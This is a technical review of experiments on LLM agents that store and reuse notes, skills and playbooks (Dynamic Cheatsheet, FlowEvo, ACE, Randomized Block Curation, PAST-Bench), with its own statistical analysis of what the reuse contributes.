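A stored procedure is most useful when every task needs it. In *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) let a model rewrite a page of notes as it worked through a series of problems. On the Game of 24, a set of arithmetic puzzles, GPT-4o solved 10 per cent with a plain prompt and 99 per cent with its notes. Most of the difference came from one short program that the model saved early on.

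### How the cheatsheet grows

The same model plays two roles. As *generator*, it receives problem *xᵢ* and the current cheatsheet *Mᵢ*, and writes an answer *yᵢ*. As *curator*, it then writes the cheatsheet for the next problem:

yᵢ = Gen(xᵢ, Mᵢ)

Mᵢ₊₁ = Cur(Mᵢ, xᵢ, yᵢ).

The curator gets no feedback on whether the answer was right, so it has to judge which methods to keep. This version is called DC-Cu, for "cumulative". In the other version, DC-RS, the curator revises the cheatsheet before the generator attempts the new problem. It bases the revision on the three most similar earlier problems, which a search retrieves along with the model's answers to them.

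Suzgun and colleagues compared these versions with several baselines:

- Plain prompt: the model gets the problem and little else.
- Empty cheatsheet: the model gets the same detailed instructions as with a cheatsheet, but the notes are always blank.
- Retrieval only: the prompt contains the three similar problems and the model's answers word for word, with no curator.
- Full history: the prompt contains all earlier problems and answers. They tried this only on two sets of 30 mathematics problems.

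The detailed instructions encourage the model to write Python code, which the harness runs, but the plain prompt doesn't mention code. Comparing a full cheatsheet with the plain prompt therefore also measures the effect of the instructions, so the empty cheatsheet is the better fresh-run control.

### Every way to make 24

In the Game of 24, the player must make 24 from four given numbers, using each exactly once and combining them by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. For 7, 7, 8 and 11, one solution is 8 × (7 + 7 − 11) = 8 × 3 = 24.

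A person looks for promising combinations, and a model that reasons in text does much the same. A program can try them all:

1. Put the four numbers in some order. There are 4! = 24 orders.
2. Choose an operation for each of the three gaps between them. There are 4³ = 64 choices.
3. Choose one of the five ways to place the brackets.
4. Calculate the result, and print the expression if it equals 24.

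That makes at most 24 × 64 × 5 = 7,680 expressions, which a computer can check almost instantly. The search finds the solution above when it tries the order 8, 7, 7, 11 with the operations ×, + and −, bracketed as 8 × ((7 + 7) − 11).

The same program works for every later puzzle because only the numbers change. It tries every permitted expression, so it finds a solution whenever one exists, including awkward ones such as 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) for 3, 3, 8 and 8. To do this, it has to skip divisions by zero and allow for tiny rounding errors. The program also checks that the result is 24, so the model doesn't need an answer key. GPT-4o therefore stored a general method for this kind of puzzle rather than a list of answers.

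### Scores with and without notes

The table gives accuracy in per cent for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Equation Balancer problems leave out the operations in equations such as 1 ? 2 ? 3 = 6, so one program can solve all of them too. The problems in the other four benchmarks need a variety of methods. They cover competition mathematics (AIME), graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond), and professional-level engineering and physics (MMLU-Pro).

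| Benchmark | GPT-4o, plain | GPT-4o, empty | GPT-4o, DC-RS | Claude, plain | Claude, empty | Claude, DC-RS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Game of 24 | 10.0 | 19.0 | 99.0 | 12.0 | 10.0 | 14.0 |
| Equation Balancer | 50.0 | 88.0 | 99.2 | 44.8 | 56.4 | 97.8 |
| AIME 2020–24 | 9.8 | 24.1 | 24.8 | 6.7 | 30.1 | 40.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 57.1 | 57.1 | 57.1 | 59.6 | 60.1 | 68.7 |
| MMLU-Pro engineering | 53.2 | 51.6 | 51.2 | 61.2 | 57.2 | 67.6 |
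| MMLU-Pro physics | 75.6 | 70.8 | 75.2 | 74.0 | 75.6 | 82.0 |

On the Game of 24, the instructions account for 9 of GPT-4o's 89 extra points and the notes for the other 80. DC-Cu, the simpler version, reached 93 per cent. Suzgun and colleagues did not test a placebo, but irrelevant text changed scores by only a few points in *SkillCenter* and *Signal or Noise?*, so the mere presence of extra text is a poor explanation for a gain of 80. Retrieval alone scored 6 per cent, less than the empty cheatsheet. Evidently, pasting in old answers was not enough and the curator had to pick out the program and record it as the method to use, probably because most of the old answers were failed attempts by hand.

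The notes helped GPT-4o very little on benchmarks whose problems share no single method. Its AIME score rose by 15 points over the plain prompt, but it gained all but 0.7 of those points (one question out of 133) with an empty cheatsheet. Claude gained 6 to 11 points from notes on these benchmarks, compared with the empty cheatsheet. In engineering and physics, it had stored short reference guides to formulas and principles. The published scores have no error bars, and a second growth run might have produced a different cheatsheet.

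Extra computation might explain Claude's gains, and Suzgun and colleagues partly tested this on the 30 AIME questions from 2024. With DC-Cu, Claude used 1,831 tokens per question and got 50.0 per cent right. A majority vote over three answers with the empty cheatsheet used roughly 3 × 494 = 1,482 tokens per question and got 33.3 per cent right. The token counts are fairly close, so the notes probably did more than provide extra attempts, although the scores differ by only five questions.

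### A skill GPT-4o already had

GPT-4o wrote the solver itself early in the series, when its cheatsheet held little that could have taught it how, and its parameters did not change. The model could therefore already write such a program, and the cheatsheet changed using one from an occasional choice to the default.

In earlier experiments, GPT-4o also tended not to use code on this puzzle. Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning*, gave OpenAI models a tool for running Python. GPT-4o answered every Game of 24 question in text, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 usually wrote code and did notably better. When told to use code, the models always did, but they scored no higher than when told to use text. Many of their programs only checked expressions the model had guessed and didn't search for new ones. In *CodeSteer*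 (2025), GPT-4o also wrote a correct program for the puzzle under one prompt and a faulty one under another.

Four tests would show more precisely what the cheatsheet contributed. The last column says whether Suzgun and colleagues ran them.

| Test | What it would show | Run? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tell a fresh run to write code | Whether the right instruction can replace the notes | Partly, with the empty cheatsheet |
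| Give the solver to another model | Whether the program helps a model that did not find it | Not reported for this puzzle |
| Change the order of the tasks | Whether the gain depends on an early lucky find | No |
| Switch to a puzzle that the solver doesn't fit | Whether the notes hold anything more general | No |

The empty-cheatsheet prompt encourages the model to write code only in general terms. It raised GPT-4o's score from 50 to 88 per cent on the Equation Balancer but only from 10 to 19 per cent on the Game of 24. A sharper test would tell the model, in a fresh run, to write a program that tries every order, operation and arrangement of brackets. If it then scored close to 99 per cent, the notes would have added nothing beyond the choice of method. This instruction would supply the key idea, so the test would measure whether the model can write the solver rather than how often it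 thinks of doing so, which the general instruction measures.

Claude would be the obvious model to give GPT-4o's solver to, because it kept working by hand and reached only 14 per cent with its own notes. If Claude scored near 99 per cent with the solver, the 85-point gap between the two models would come from what each had saved, since Claude was 2 points ahead with the plain prompt. Suzgun and colleagues tried passing notes from larger models to smaller ones. They mention "mixed results" without figures, and suggest that a smaller model may be unable to interpret or refine the strategies it receives.

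They also attribute Claude's low score to a limited capacity to identify and store reusable strategies. But Claude did store a code-based method for the Equation Balancer, where it reached 98 per cent. Claude may also have been unlucky. If it had a 1 per cent chance of writing a working solver on each puzzle, it would finish 100 puzzles without one in 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37 per cent of growth runs. Repeating the run several times in different orders would help distinguish these explanations.

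The order of such similar puzzles should matter less for a model that finds the solver easily. A model with a 19 per cent chance on each puzzle would fail about four times on average before its first success, losing about 4 points over 100 puzzles. Order could matter more on mixed problems, where an early lesson may help with some later tasks and hurt performance on others. Suzgun and colleagues suggest presenting simple or typical problems first, but they did not test this.

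An evaluator can change the puzzle in steps, each further from the Game of 24. If the target is 36 instead of 24, the model has to change one number in the stored program. With five numbers, it must also extend the search to 14 bracket patterns and 430,080 expressions. In the Equation Balancer, trying every operation still works, but the order of the numbers is fixed. The program is useless for a crossword clue, and a model that tried to apply it anyway would do worse than one with no notes. The step at which the score falls back to the fresh-run level would show how general the stored method is.

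### Household chores

Many real tasks also recur with small changes. *FlowEvo* (Ren, Yue and colleagues, 2026) studied this in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent reads descriptions of rooms and types commands. ALFWorld's 134 test tasks belong to six types, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. When the agent succeeds, FlowEvo turns its actions into a template: go to the object, take it, go to the microwave, heat it, go to the destination, put it down. On a later task of the same type, the system either fills in the new object and locations and runs the template directly, or shows the template to the model as guidance.

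Ren, Yue and colleagues added one part of the system at a time, using GPT-4o-mini and averaging over three runs.

| System | Success (%) |
| --- | --- |
| No stored skills | 33.6 |
| Skills stored but not reused | 38.8 |
| Reuse switched on | 80.6 |
| Harmful skills removed | 85.6 |

The increase from 38.8 to 80.6 per cent, about 56 more tasks, measures reuse unusually directly because both systems store skills but only one uses them. In one run that the researchers examined closely, the agent tried to run a template on 101 of the 134 tasks and succeeded on 99 of them. The template was enough by itself on 67 of the 101, and the model had to step in on the other 34. After the first reuse, the agent used no more tokens than the agent without skills, so extra computation can't explain the gain.

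The evidence for removing harmful skills is weaker. In one run, the system suppressed a template for moving two objects because the agent had succeeded in 2 of 14 attempts with it and 1 of 3 without it. If the template made no difference, the three attempts without it would still include at least one of the three successes 46 per cent of the time by chance.

### Phone apps with new details

*Reflect, Revise, Reuse* also tests EvoSkill-GUI, an agent that operates apps and revises its skills, on AndroidWorld. This benchmark has 116 phone tasks whose details, such as names or dates, depend on a random seed. In phase 1, the agent built its skill library on one version of the tasks. In phase 2, it attempted a second version and drew on the library for every task.

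| Phase | Without skills (%) | With skills (%) | Extra tasks solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (seed 30) | 68.1 | 70.7 | 3 |
| 2 (seed 42) | 55.2 | 61.2 | 7 |

The success rate with skills fell between the phases even though the library had grown. The success rate without skills fell further, so the second version was probably harder.

Without skills, the agent failed 89 of the 232 tasks over both phases. *Reflect, Revise, Reuse* reports that EvoSkill-GUI recovered 27 of 89 failures, but it solved only ten more tasks in total than the agent without skills. If the 89 failures are the same, EvoSkill-GUI must also have failed 17 tasks that the agent without skills solved. A McNemar test on 27 gains and 17 losses gives p ≈ 0.17, so chance could explain the net gain.

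### Why recurring tasks say little about new ones

These experiments, especially FlowEvo's, are good evidence that reuse can help. In ALFWorld, the object and its location differ from task to task, so a copied answer would fail. The agent also encounters each task before any template can include it, and the comparison uses the same tasks with reuse on and off. A company whose agents process similar invoices every day could reasonably expect the same kind of benefit.

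They are weak evidence of transfer to new kinds of task because nearly every later task resembles an earlier one. ALFWorld labels the 134 tasks "out of distribution", but FlowEvo builds its templates from those same tasks, so the task types soon become familiar. FlowEvo also starts each benchmark with an empty library, which rules out transfer between benchmarks. Ren, Yue and colleagues found that directly running stored skills added little on mathematics problems, which rarely repeat. EvoSkill-GUI acknowledges that its reuse rate comes from variants of the same task family.

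How much a stored procedure is worth therefore depends on how often it fits. If it fits a share *r* of future tasks, raises success on those by *g* points and lowers it on the rest by *h*, the overall change is

r × g − (1 − r) × h.

All the tasks in this benchmark are Game of 24 puzzles (*r* = 1), so GPT-4o gains the full 80 points. If only one task in ten were such a puzzle, and the irrelevant solver lowered the score on the others by 1 point, the overall gain would be 0.1 × 80 − 0.9 × 1 = 7.1 points.

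EvoSkill-GUI also built a library from 87 tasks in MobileWorld, another phone benchmark, and tested it on 30 tasks not used to build it. The baseline was an agent without skills that had three independent attempts at each task.

| Held-out tasks | EvoSkill-GUI solved | Baseline solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 for which it retrieved a stored skill | 12 | 7 |
| 14 for which it found no suitable skill | 10 | 5 |

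The researchers take the five extra successes in the top row as evidence of transfer. But EvoSkill-GUI also gained five on the tasks where it had no stored skill and had to write one, so writing a skill and revising it after a failure may have produced much of the gain in both groups. Rerunning the 16 tasks with an empty library would show how much the stored skills added.

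## ACE playbooks: regrowing the notes and including them at random

GPT-4o's stored solver for the Game of 24 was correct, and every later puzzle needed it. But most stored lessons are advice that may be wrong or apply only sometimes, and the agent that wrote them usually decides which to keep. To test how well this works, Pham and colleagues built several playbooks from the same tasks, then switched parts of them on and off at random. Some playbooks raised success by more than 20 points, while others built the same way lowered it by more than 50.

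### How ACE grows a playbook

Most of their experiments used ACE, which *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced to fix a weakness of Dynamic Cheatsheet. Dynamic Cheatsheet rewrites all its notes at once and can lose most of them. In that paper's tests on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate simulated apps such as email and a music player, a single rewrite shrank the notes from 18,282 tokens to 122. Accuracy fell from 66.7 to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent of an agent without notes.

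ACE adds short, numbered lessons to a list instead. It has three roles, which the same model usually plays:

1. The *Generator* attempts a task with the whole playbook in its prompt.
2. The *Reflector* reads the record of the attempt and any feedback, works out what to learn from it, and tags existing lessons as helpful, harmful or neutral.
3. The *Curator* writes new lessons, and an ordinary program appends them to the list and merges near-duplicates.

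Each lesson has a count of its helpful and harmful tags. For example, one lesson, which was to take ID numbers from the results of earlier calls and never guess them, had 166 helpful tags and no harmful ones.

Versions of ACE treat the tags differently. Pham and colleagues hid them from the Generator. In *AgentStream* (2026), the prompt shows the tag counts and tells the agent to prefer lessons with many helpful tags and few harmful ones, so a wrong tag can directly affect what the agent does. Zhang and colleagues describe pruning as part of the design, but *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) notes that the published program only appends entries and doesn't prune them effectively. Pham and colleagues didn't remove lessons in their experiments either, so a bad one stayed in the prompt for every later task.

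Zhang and colleagues reported that, with DeepSeek-V3.1, the average AppWorld score rose from 42.4 to 59.4 when the Reflector could see correct solutions to the training tasks, and to 57.2 when it couldn't. Each figure is a single score, with no indication of how much it would vary between growth runs.

They also tested ACE with a Reflector told to give harmful advice. On a set of questions about financial documents, accuracy was 70.7 per cent without a playbook, 76.1 per cent when one reflection in five was harmful, and 66.7 per cent when all of them were. They concluded that ACE tolerates a fair amount of bad advice. But the worst lessons Pham and colleagues found came from Reflectors that had not been told to give harmful advice.

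### Three playbooks from the same tasks

Pham and colleagues used the open models Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B, whose names end with their size in billions of parameters. The benchmarks were AppWorld, the simulated household ALFWorld, and WebShop, in which an agent must find and buy a product that fits a description. The researchers split each benchmark into training tasks for growing playbooks, practice tasks for deciding what to serve, and evaluation tasks for the final score. AppWorld had 90 training tasks, 57 practice tasks and 168 evaluation tasks.

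On AppWorld, the Reflector received one of two kinds of feedback: either whether the agent had passed the task, or the result of every unit test, each of which checks one part of the outcome. Counting AppWorld twice for the two kinds of feedback, three models on three benchmarks would make twelve settings for ACE. There were eleven because the small Qwen model was not tested on ALFWorld, where it solved almost nothing.

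They grew three playbooks in each setting, going through the training tasks up to five times for each. Retesting the same playbook changed its score by at most 5.0 points, so they called a playbook harmful if the agent scored more than 5 points lower with it than with no playbook. The table shows the success rate in per cent for six of the settings (for WebShop, a purchase score out of 100).

| Setting | No playbook | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
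| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 27B, ALFWorld | 74.9 | 97.5 | 93.8 | 77.9 |
| Qwen 27B, AppWorld, pass/fail | 78.4 | 31.2 | 17.7 | 8.7 |
| Qwen 27B, AppWorld, unit tests | 78.4 | 82.5 | 58.9 | 30.0 |
| Qwen 9B, AppWorld, pass/fail | 19.8 | 13.5 | 40.1 | 11.5 |
| Gemma 31B, AppWorld, pass/fail | 70.6 | 15.9 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Gemma 31B, WebShop | 47.7 | 57.0 | 57.1 | 55.9 |

The first playbook for Qwen 27B on ALFWorld raised success from 74.9 to 97.5 per cent. The same model's third playbook on AppWorld with pass/fail feedback lowered success by 69.6 points, the largest loss in any setting. Across the eleven settings, the playbook from the first growth run helped in five, made little difference in two and hurt performance in four.

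The third row shows that a single growth run can be misleading. The same model, procedure and training tasks produced three playbooks that scored 82.5, 58.9 and 30.0 per cent, against 78.4 per cent without a playbook. Pham and colleagues count the first as helpful, but its 4.1-point lead is within their own 5-point margin, so it is safer to treat it as level with the score without a playbook.

An evaluator who had grown only the first playbook would have missed the danger. Its score of 82.5 comes from 168 tasks with three attempts each. If those 504 attempts were independent, the standard error would be about 1.7 points, while the standard deviation across the three playbooks is 26 points. More test tasks would make the first playbook's score more precise but would barely help predict the next playbook's score. Showing that ACE helps a model, rather than that one particular playbook does,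 requires growing several playbooks.

Even three playbooks can be too few. All three in the second row were harmful. Pham and colleagues later grew three more in that setting, with up to ten passes through the training tasks. The new playbooks averaged 64.0 per cent, and at least one reached 86.3, almost 8 points above the score without a playbook. The extra passes may have helped, but the first three scores gave no reason to expect a playbook this good.

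### Why the runs differ

The growth runs with the Qwen models differed in the order of the training tasks and in the random choices the models made. Gemma's runs also differed in numerical precision. The results therefore can't show how much of the variation came from task order alone.

*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) isolates the effect of episode order by comparing three learning methods on the same five episodes in three different orders, with the same random seeds and held-out tasks. A different method ranked first under each order. With only five episodes, each one has a large influence, so order may matter less in longer runs. In *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026), the variation on ALFWorld was much smaller, with standard deviations of 1.8 from task order and 1.1 from the model's random choices.

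Ye and colleagues report results for a proprietary model, GPT-5-mini, and two other memory systems. Adding a memory increased the standard deviation between runs in 17 of 24 comparisons and reduced it in five. Each standard deviation came from only three runs, so individual comparisons are unreliable, but together they suggest that adding a memory increases variation.

They also traced how a chance event can affect many of an agent's later answers through its notes. WebArena's map website sometimes failed to load. The agent then estimated distances with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a sphere. This occasionally produced the right answer, and the agent saved the workaround as a lesson. The earlier the lesson entered the memory, the more often the agent retrieved it on later tasks, even though those tasks called for the website's route planner.

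### A harmful rule with 123 helpful tags

To try to remove bad lessons, Pham and colleagues cut each playbook to 40 per cent of its length, keeping the lessons with the largest share of helpful tags. In three of the four settings where the first playbook was harmful, the shortened version was harmful too.

For Qwen 27B with pass/fail feedback, the most harmful group of lessons included the rule quoted earlier, which was to always give a non-empty answer with `complete_task`, the command that closes a task. Many tasks, such as deleting old messages, require no answer, and the agent can fail them by giving one. The AppWorld prompt that Zhang and colleagues published instructs the agent to omit the answer for such tasks. Pham and colleagues took their prompt from ACE's code, so the rule probably contradicted the agent's standing instructions.

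The model answered 69.0 per cent of the tasks that expected no answer when this group of lessons was in its prompt, and 37.5 per cent when it was not. The Reflector had tagged the rule as helpful 123 times and never as harmful.

The Reflector was unlikely to detect the damage, because it saw only runs with the rule in the prompt. Suppose a rule lowers success from 80 to 50 per cent, and the agent follows it on 100 tasks. The agent still succeeds on 50 of them, and the Reflector can tag the rule as helpful each time. The other 50 look like ordinary failures, and nothing in the record shows that the agent would have passed 30 of them without the rule.

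When the Reflector was given better feedback, showing which unit tests had failed, it wrote no such rule. But two of the three playbooks that Qwen 27B grew with this feedback were still harmful.

Across 81 groups of lessons, the rank correlation between helpful tags and measured effects was only 0.21, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. The tags were sometimes right. On WebShop, for example, the smaller Qwen model wrote lessons that made it keep rechecking products or give up on them, and its Reflector tagged the worst group as harmful 586 times and as helpful 133 times.

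Pham and colleagues also tried replacing the benchmark's success check with a model's judgment of whether the agent had reached its goal. They used several prompts and a judge from another model, but lessons selected using these judgments failed in both AppWorld settings they tested. The measurement therefore needs a reliable check of the outcome.

### A coin toss for every block

To measure what the lessons do, Pham and colleagues developed Randomized Block Curation. It begins with an experiment on the practice tasks:

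1. Sort the lessons into eight blocks by similarity of meaning.
2. Before each attempt at a practice task, toss a fair coin for every block and put only the winning blocks in the prompt.
3. Record whether the agent succeeds.
4. For each block, subtract the mean success of attempts without it from the mean success of attempts with it.

Let *V*(*T*) be mean success with the set of blocks *T* in the prompt. The effect of block *j* is

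θⱼ = E[V(T ∪ {j}) − V(T)],

where *T* is a random selection of the other blocks. It is the average gain from adding block *j*, with every combination of the other blocks counting equally.

The comparison in step 4 gives an unbiased estimate of θⱼ, meaning that the estimates would average out to θⱼ over many repetitions of the experiment. The coin flip for block *j* is independent of the task and of the other flips, so attempts with and without the block have, on average, the same mix of easy and hard tasks and the same mix of other blocks. The only systematic difference between them is the block itself.

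Ordinary use of a memory offers no such guarantee. Suppose an agent retrieves its lesson on refunds only for refund tasks, which are hard. It succeeds on 40 per cent of those tasks and 70 per cent of all others. The lesson would seem to lower the success rate by 30 percentage points even if it had no effect.

The number of attempts limits how small an effect the experiment can detect. With *n* attempts, the variance of each estimate is about 4σ²/*n*, where σ is the standard deviation of success after allowing for the difficulty of the task. On AppWorld *n* was 684, and σ for a pass/fail result is at most about 0.5, so the standard error is at most

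2 × 0.5 / √684 = 0.038, or 3.8 points.

The researchers test lessons in blocks because a 1-point effect from a single lesson would be too small to distinguish from noise. The `complete_task` block, by contrast, had an estimated effect of −31.8 points.

Every attempt provides information about all eight blocks. Removing one block at a time would require 4.5 times as many attempts for the same precision.

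### Two blocks that depend on each other

Blocks can interact. For example, block A might explain how to look up a person's contact details, while block B tells the agent to confirm the recipient's details before sending money. B would prevent mistakes when A is included, but without A the agent would waste steps trying to confirm details it can't find.

| Blocks in the prompt | Success (%) |
| --- | --- |
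| Neither | 50 |
| A only | 60 |
| B only | 40 |
| A and B | 70 |

Fair coins make all four combinations equally likely. Attempts with A succeed (60 + 70) / 2 = 65 per cent of the time and attempts without it (50 + 40) / 2 = 45 per cent, so the effect of A is 20 points. The definition gives the same result:

θ_A = ½ × [(60 − 50) + (70 − 40)] = 20

θ_B = ½ × [(40 − 50) + (70 − 60)] = 0.

B's average effect is zero, but B lowers the score by 10 points without A and raises it by 10 points with A.

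Removing one block at a time from the full playbook would give different estimates. Success falls by 30 points without A and by 10 without B. These losses total 40 points, even though the two blocks together raise success by only 20, because both losses include the benefit of combining the blocks.

If the agent kept only blocks with a positive effect, it would keep A and reach 60 per cent, while the whole playbook reaches 70. A method that selects blocks by their average effects therefore has to compare the performance of its selection with that of the whole playbook.

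### Choosing what to serve

Randomized Block Curation keeps the blocks in each playbook that have positive estimated effects, starting with the largest effect, up to 40 per cent of the playbook's original length. Three growth runs give seven candidates: three shortened playbooks, three whole ones and no playbook. The system tests each candidate on 140 to 171 new attempts at practice tasks and uses the one with the highest score.

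The comparison includes the whole playbooks in case their blocks work best together, and the empty one in case all three growth runs went badly. The new attempts matter because some blocks will have looked good by luck in the first experiment, as the winning prompts did in the loops that Hu and Tang studied. The best of the seven scores is also likely to be somewhat inflated by luck, so Pham and colleagues report final results on the separate evaluation tasks.

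The table gives average success over the eleven ACE settings and eight settings with Dynamic Cheatsheet.

| What the agent receives | ACE | Dynamic Cheatsheet | All 19 settings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No playbook | 54.4 | 53.8 | 54.1 |
| Whole playbook, average of three | 51.2 | 61.3 | 55.5 |
| Lessons chosen by the system's own judgement | 50.9 | 57.7 | 53.8 |
| Best whole playbook or none, chosen on practice tasks | 66.1 | 66.9 | 66.4 |
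| Randomized Block Curation | 67.2 | 66.5 | 66.9 |

Randomized Block Curation reached 66.9 per cent, compared with 55.5 for whole playbooks, 54.1 for no playbook and 53.8 for the systems' own selections. Nearly all of the gain came from growing three playbooks and testing them before use. Choosing among whole playbooks and no playbook gave 66.4, so selecting individual blocks added half a point.

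Selecting blocks helped more where playbooks had grown long or had all turned out badly. After up to ten passes with unit-test feedback, Qwen 27B's whole playbooks averaged 46.6 per cent. None of them beat the empty playbook on the practice tasks, so choosing among whole playbooks meant using the empty one, and success stayed at 78.4 per cent. Selecting blocks raised success to 84.9 per cent with less than a third of the text. The harmful playbooks evidently contained useful lessons alongside the bad ones.

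With ACE, the final choice never scored more than 0.8 points below using no playbook. With Dynamic Cheatsheet, it scored 7.1 points below in one AppWorld setting. The practice tasks in that setting came from a different part of the benchmark than the evaluation tasks, which probably explains much of the loss.

### What the measurement costs

Growing one ACE playbook took 227 million tokens on average. The full procedure with three growth runs took 1,162 million, about five times as much. Randomized Block Curation with two growth runs reached a success rate of 65.7 per cent using 778 million tokens, while choosing the best of three whole playbooks reached 66.1 per cent using 814 million. The random experiment therefore produced shorter prompts but no more success for a similar number of tokens.

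An evaluator who only wants to know which notes matter can stop after the random experiment. The experiment used 94 million tokens on top of those used to grow one playbook, and it requires practice tasks that resemble the real ones and have checkable outcomes.

These experiments did not include a compute-matched fresh agent. The agent without a playbook used 59,000 tokens per task, compared with 138,000 for Randomized Block Curation, and got no extra attempts to make up for that difference or for the compute used to grow the playbooks.

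The evidence for the method also comes only from open models of modest size, with step-by-step reasoning switched off in the main experiments. Pham and colleagues regrew one WebShop playbook with reasoning switched on, and it still hurt performance: the agent scored 26.4 with the playbook and 46.3 without one. Ye and colleagues found unstable memories with GPT-5-mini but did not test random inclusion.

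### Lessons that help on some tasks only

The estimated effects are averages over tasks as well as over other blocks. A block that raises success by 20 points on a quarter of tasks and lowers it by 10 on the rest has an average effect of −2.5 points, so the system drops it even on the tasks where it helps.

An evaluator could estimate the effect separately for each type of task, but an estimate based on a quarter of the attempts would have twice the standard error, as much as 7.6 points on AppWorld.

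*When Should Agents Remember?* proposes giving each lesson a condition that specifies when it applies. Its system adds the lesson to the agent temporarily and tests it on tasks where it should help, on similar-looking tasks where it should not apply, and on tasks the agent already solves. It stores the lesson only if the gain on the first group is large enough and the damage on the others is small. If the failures share a recognisable feature, the system narrows the condition once and tests again. In the reported experiments, 3.6 per cent of the stored lessons were harmful. The effect of a single lesson is often too small to measure without a great many attempts, which is why Pham and colleagues used blocks instead of testing lessons one at a time.

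## PAST-Bench: the same later task with and without retained state

PAST-Bench, released by Xue and colleagues in August 2026, tests personal agents, which are assistants that keep a user's preferences, procedures and history from one session to the next. Each agent attempts the same later task with and without access to everything it has retained, whereas Pham and colleagues switched groups of lessons on and off. All seven models tested scored higher on average with access to retained state, but the gains were large for remembered facts and mostly small for procedures.

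### A fresh session for every episode

PAST-Bench has 204 *episodes*, each of which is one task in a new session. They are grouped into 26 scenarios, or task families. The episodes in a family run in a fixed order and depend on the same piece of information. Each family tests one of four capabilities.

| Capability | Families | Episodes | What the agent must do later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory | 5 | 41 | Recall a preference, limit or exception and apply it |
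| Procedural reuse | 8 | 64 | Carry out a saved procedure in the right order |
| Information gathering | 6 | 48 | Consult a stored record at the right moment |
| Update | 7 | 51 | Use a corrected fact or rule instead of the old one |

The benchmark clears the conversation after every episode, so earlier work can help only through the agent's memory, skills, saved files or a searchable history of past sessions. The agent may not have written all of this itself, because an agent framework may log sessions automatically. For information gathering, the benchmark places the record in the store before the first episode, so gains there show that the agent looks things up, not that it writes useful notes.

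All tasks are synthetic. Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the prompts, graders and expected artefacts, and at least one researcher checked each task family. Both models are also among the seven under test.

### One corrected date

One update family concerns the release freeze date of a software project called Phoenix, after which nobody may change the software. The family's episodes have four roles.

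1. *Cold*: the agent meets this kind of task before it has had a chance to save anything.
2. *Learning*: the agent reads a correction, which says that the freeze has moved from 14 June to 16 June.
3. *Evaluation*: in a new session, the agent must list the action items in a planning note, include the current freeze date, and share the note with the people responsible. The note doesn't give the date.
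4. *Control*: a variant of the situation tests whether the agent could have succeeded without reusing the correction properly.

In one evaluation episode, the agent framework Hermes, running on the model MiniMax-M2.7, listed the action items but told the user to ask the project's owners for the date. Hermes+, Xue and colleagues' modified version, gave the correct date. An agent could also fail by answering 14 June, which would mean it had kept the old fact and missed or ignored the correction.

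### Why the first attempt is the wrong baseline

The agent attempts every evaluation episode with retained state switched on and switched off. The prompt, grader, tools and random seed stay the same. For a family *f*, let S be the mean score on its evaluation episodes. The gap is

Δ_f = S_f(on) − S_f(off).

The gap between scores with and without retained state is the difference V(P) − V(∅) from the start of the report, measured on later tasks. Xue and colleagues average the gaps within each capability and then across the four capabilities. Completing the task counts for 80 per cent of the score and recovering from tool errors for 20 per cent, while a safety violation reduces the score to zero. The scores are therefore not success rates, since an agent that completes nothing but causes no errors still scores 0.2.

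A tester might be tempted to subtract the cold score instead, since the agent had saved nothing at that point. But the cold episode is a different task. In an invented example, an agent scores 0.45 on the cold episode and 0.70 on a later one with its notes. Without its notes, it scores 0.60 on the later one. Then

0.70 − 0.45 = (0.70 − 0.60) + (0.60 − 0.45) = 0.10 + 0.15.

The notes contributed 0.10, and the rest of the rise came from the later task being easier. The cold comparison can also understate the effect of notes. If the later task is so hard that the agent scores 0.30 without notes and 0.45 with them, the comparison shows no improvement. Xue and colleagues therefore use cold scores only to judge how hard a family is and how much room it leaves for improvement.

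The matched pair can still differ by chance. GPT-5.4, for example, ran at its default temperature of 1, so it chose its words partly at random, and a shared seed for the task doesn't fix those choices. The agent without retained state also gets no extra computation to make up for the learning episodes. Xue and colleagues call their method "a strong design control rather than a causal proof".

### Four kinds of control episode

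The control episodes test for other ways to get a good score. The last column gives an invented example of each for the Phoenix family.

| Control | What the benchmark changes | Possible version for Phoenix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No retention | It removes the earlier state | Nothing about the freeze is in the store, so a correct date must come from a leak |
| Distractor | It adds irrelevant or similar-looking information | The store also holds another project's freeze date |
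| Stale state | It exposes an obsolete memory | The store offers 14 June |
| Wrong mechanism | It offers an incorrect skill or the wrong source | A saved procedure for planning rollouts appears in place of the correction |

Xue and colleagues accept a family's gap as evidence of improvement only if it exceeds an upper bound they derive from these controls. For instance, if shortcuts alone could produce a gain of 0.20, a gap of 0.15 would not count. Their table of results by family lists gaps but no control scores, so it doesn't show which families passed.

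### Facts helped more than procedures

The next table shows average scores for seven models in Hermes, followed by the gap for each capability. Some gaps differ by 0.01 from the difference between the printed scores because of rounding.

| Model | State off | State on | Gap | Memory | Procedures | Information | Update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
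| Kimi K2.6 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.28 |

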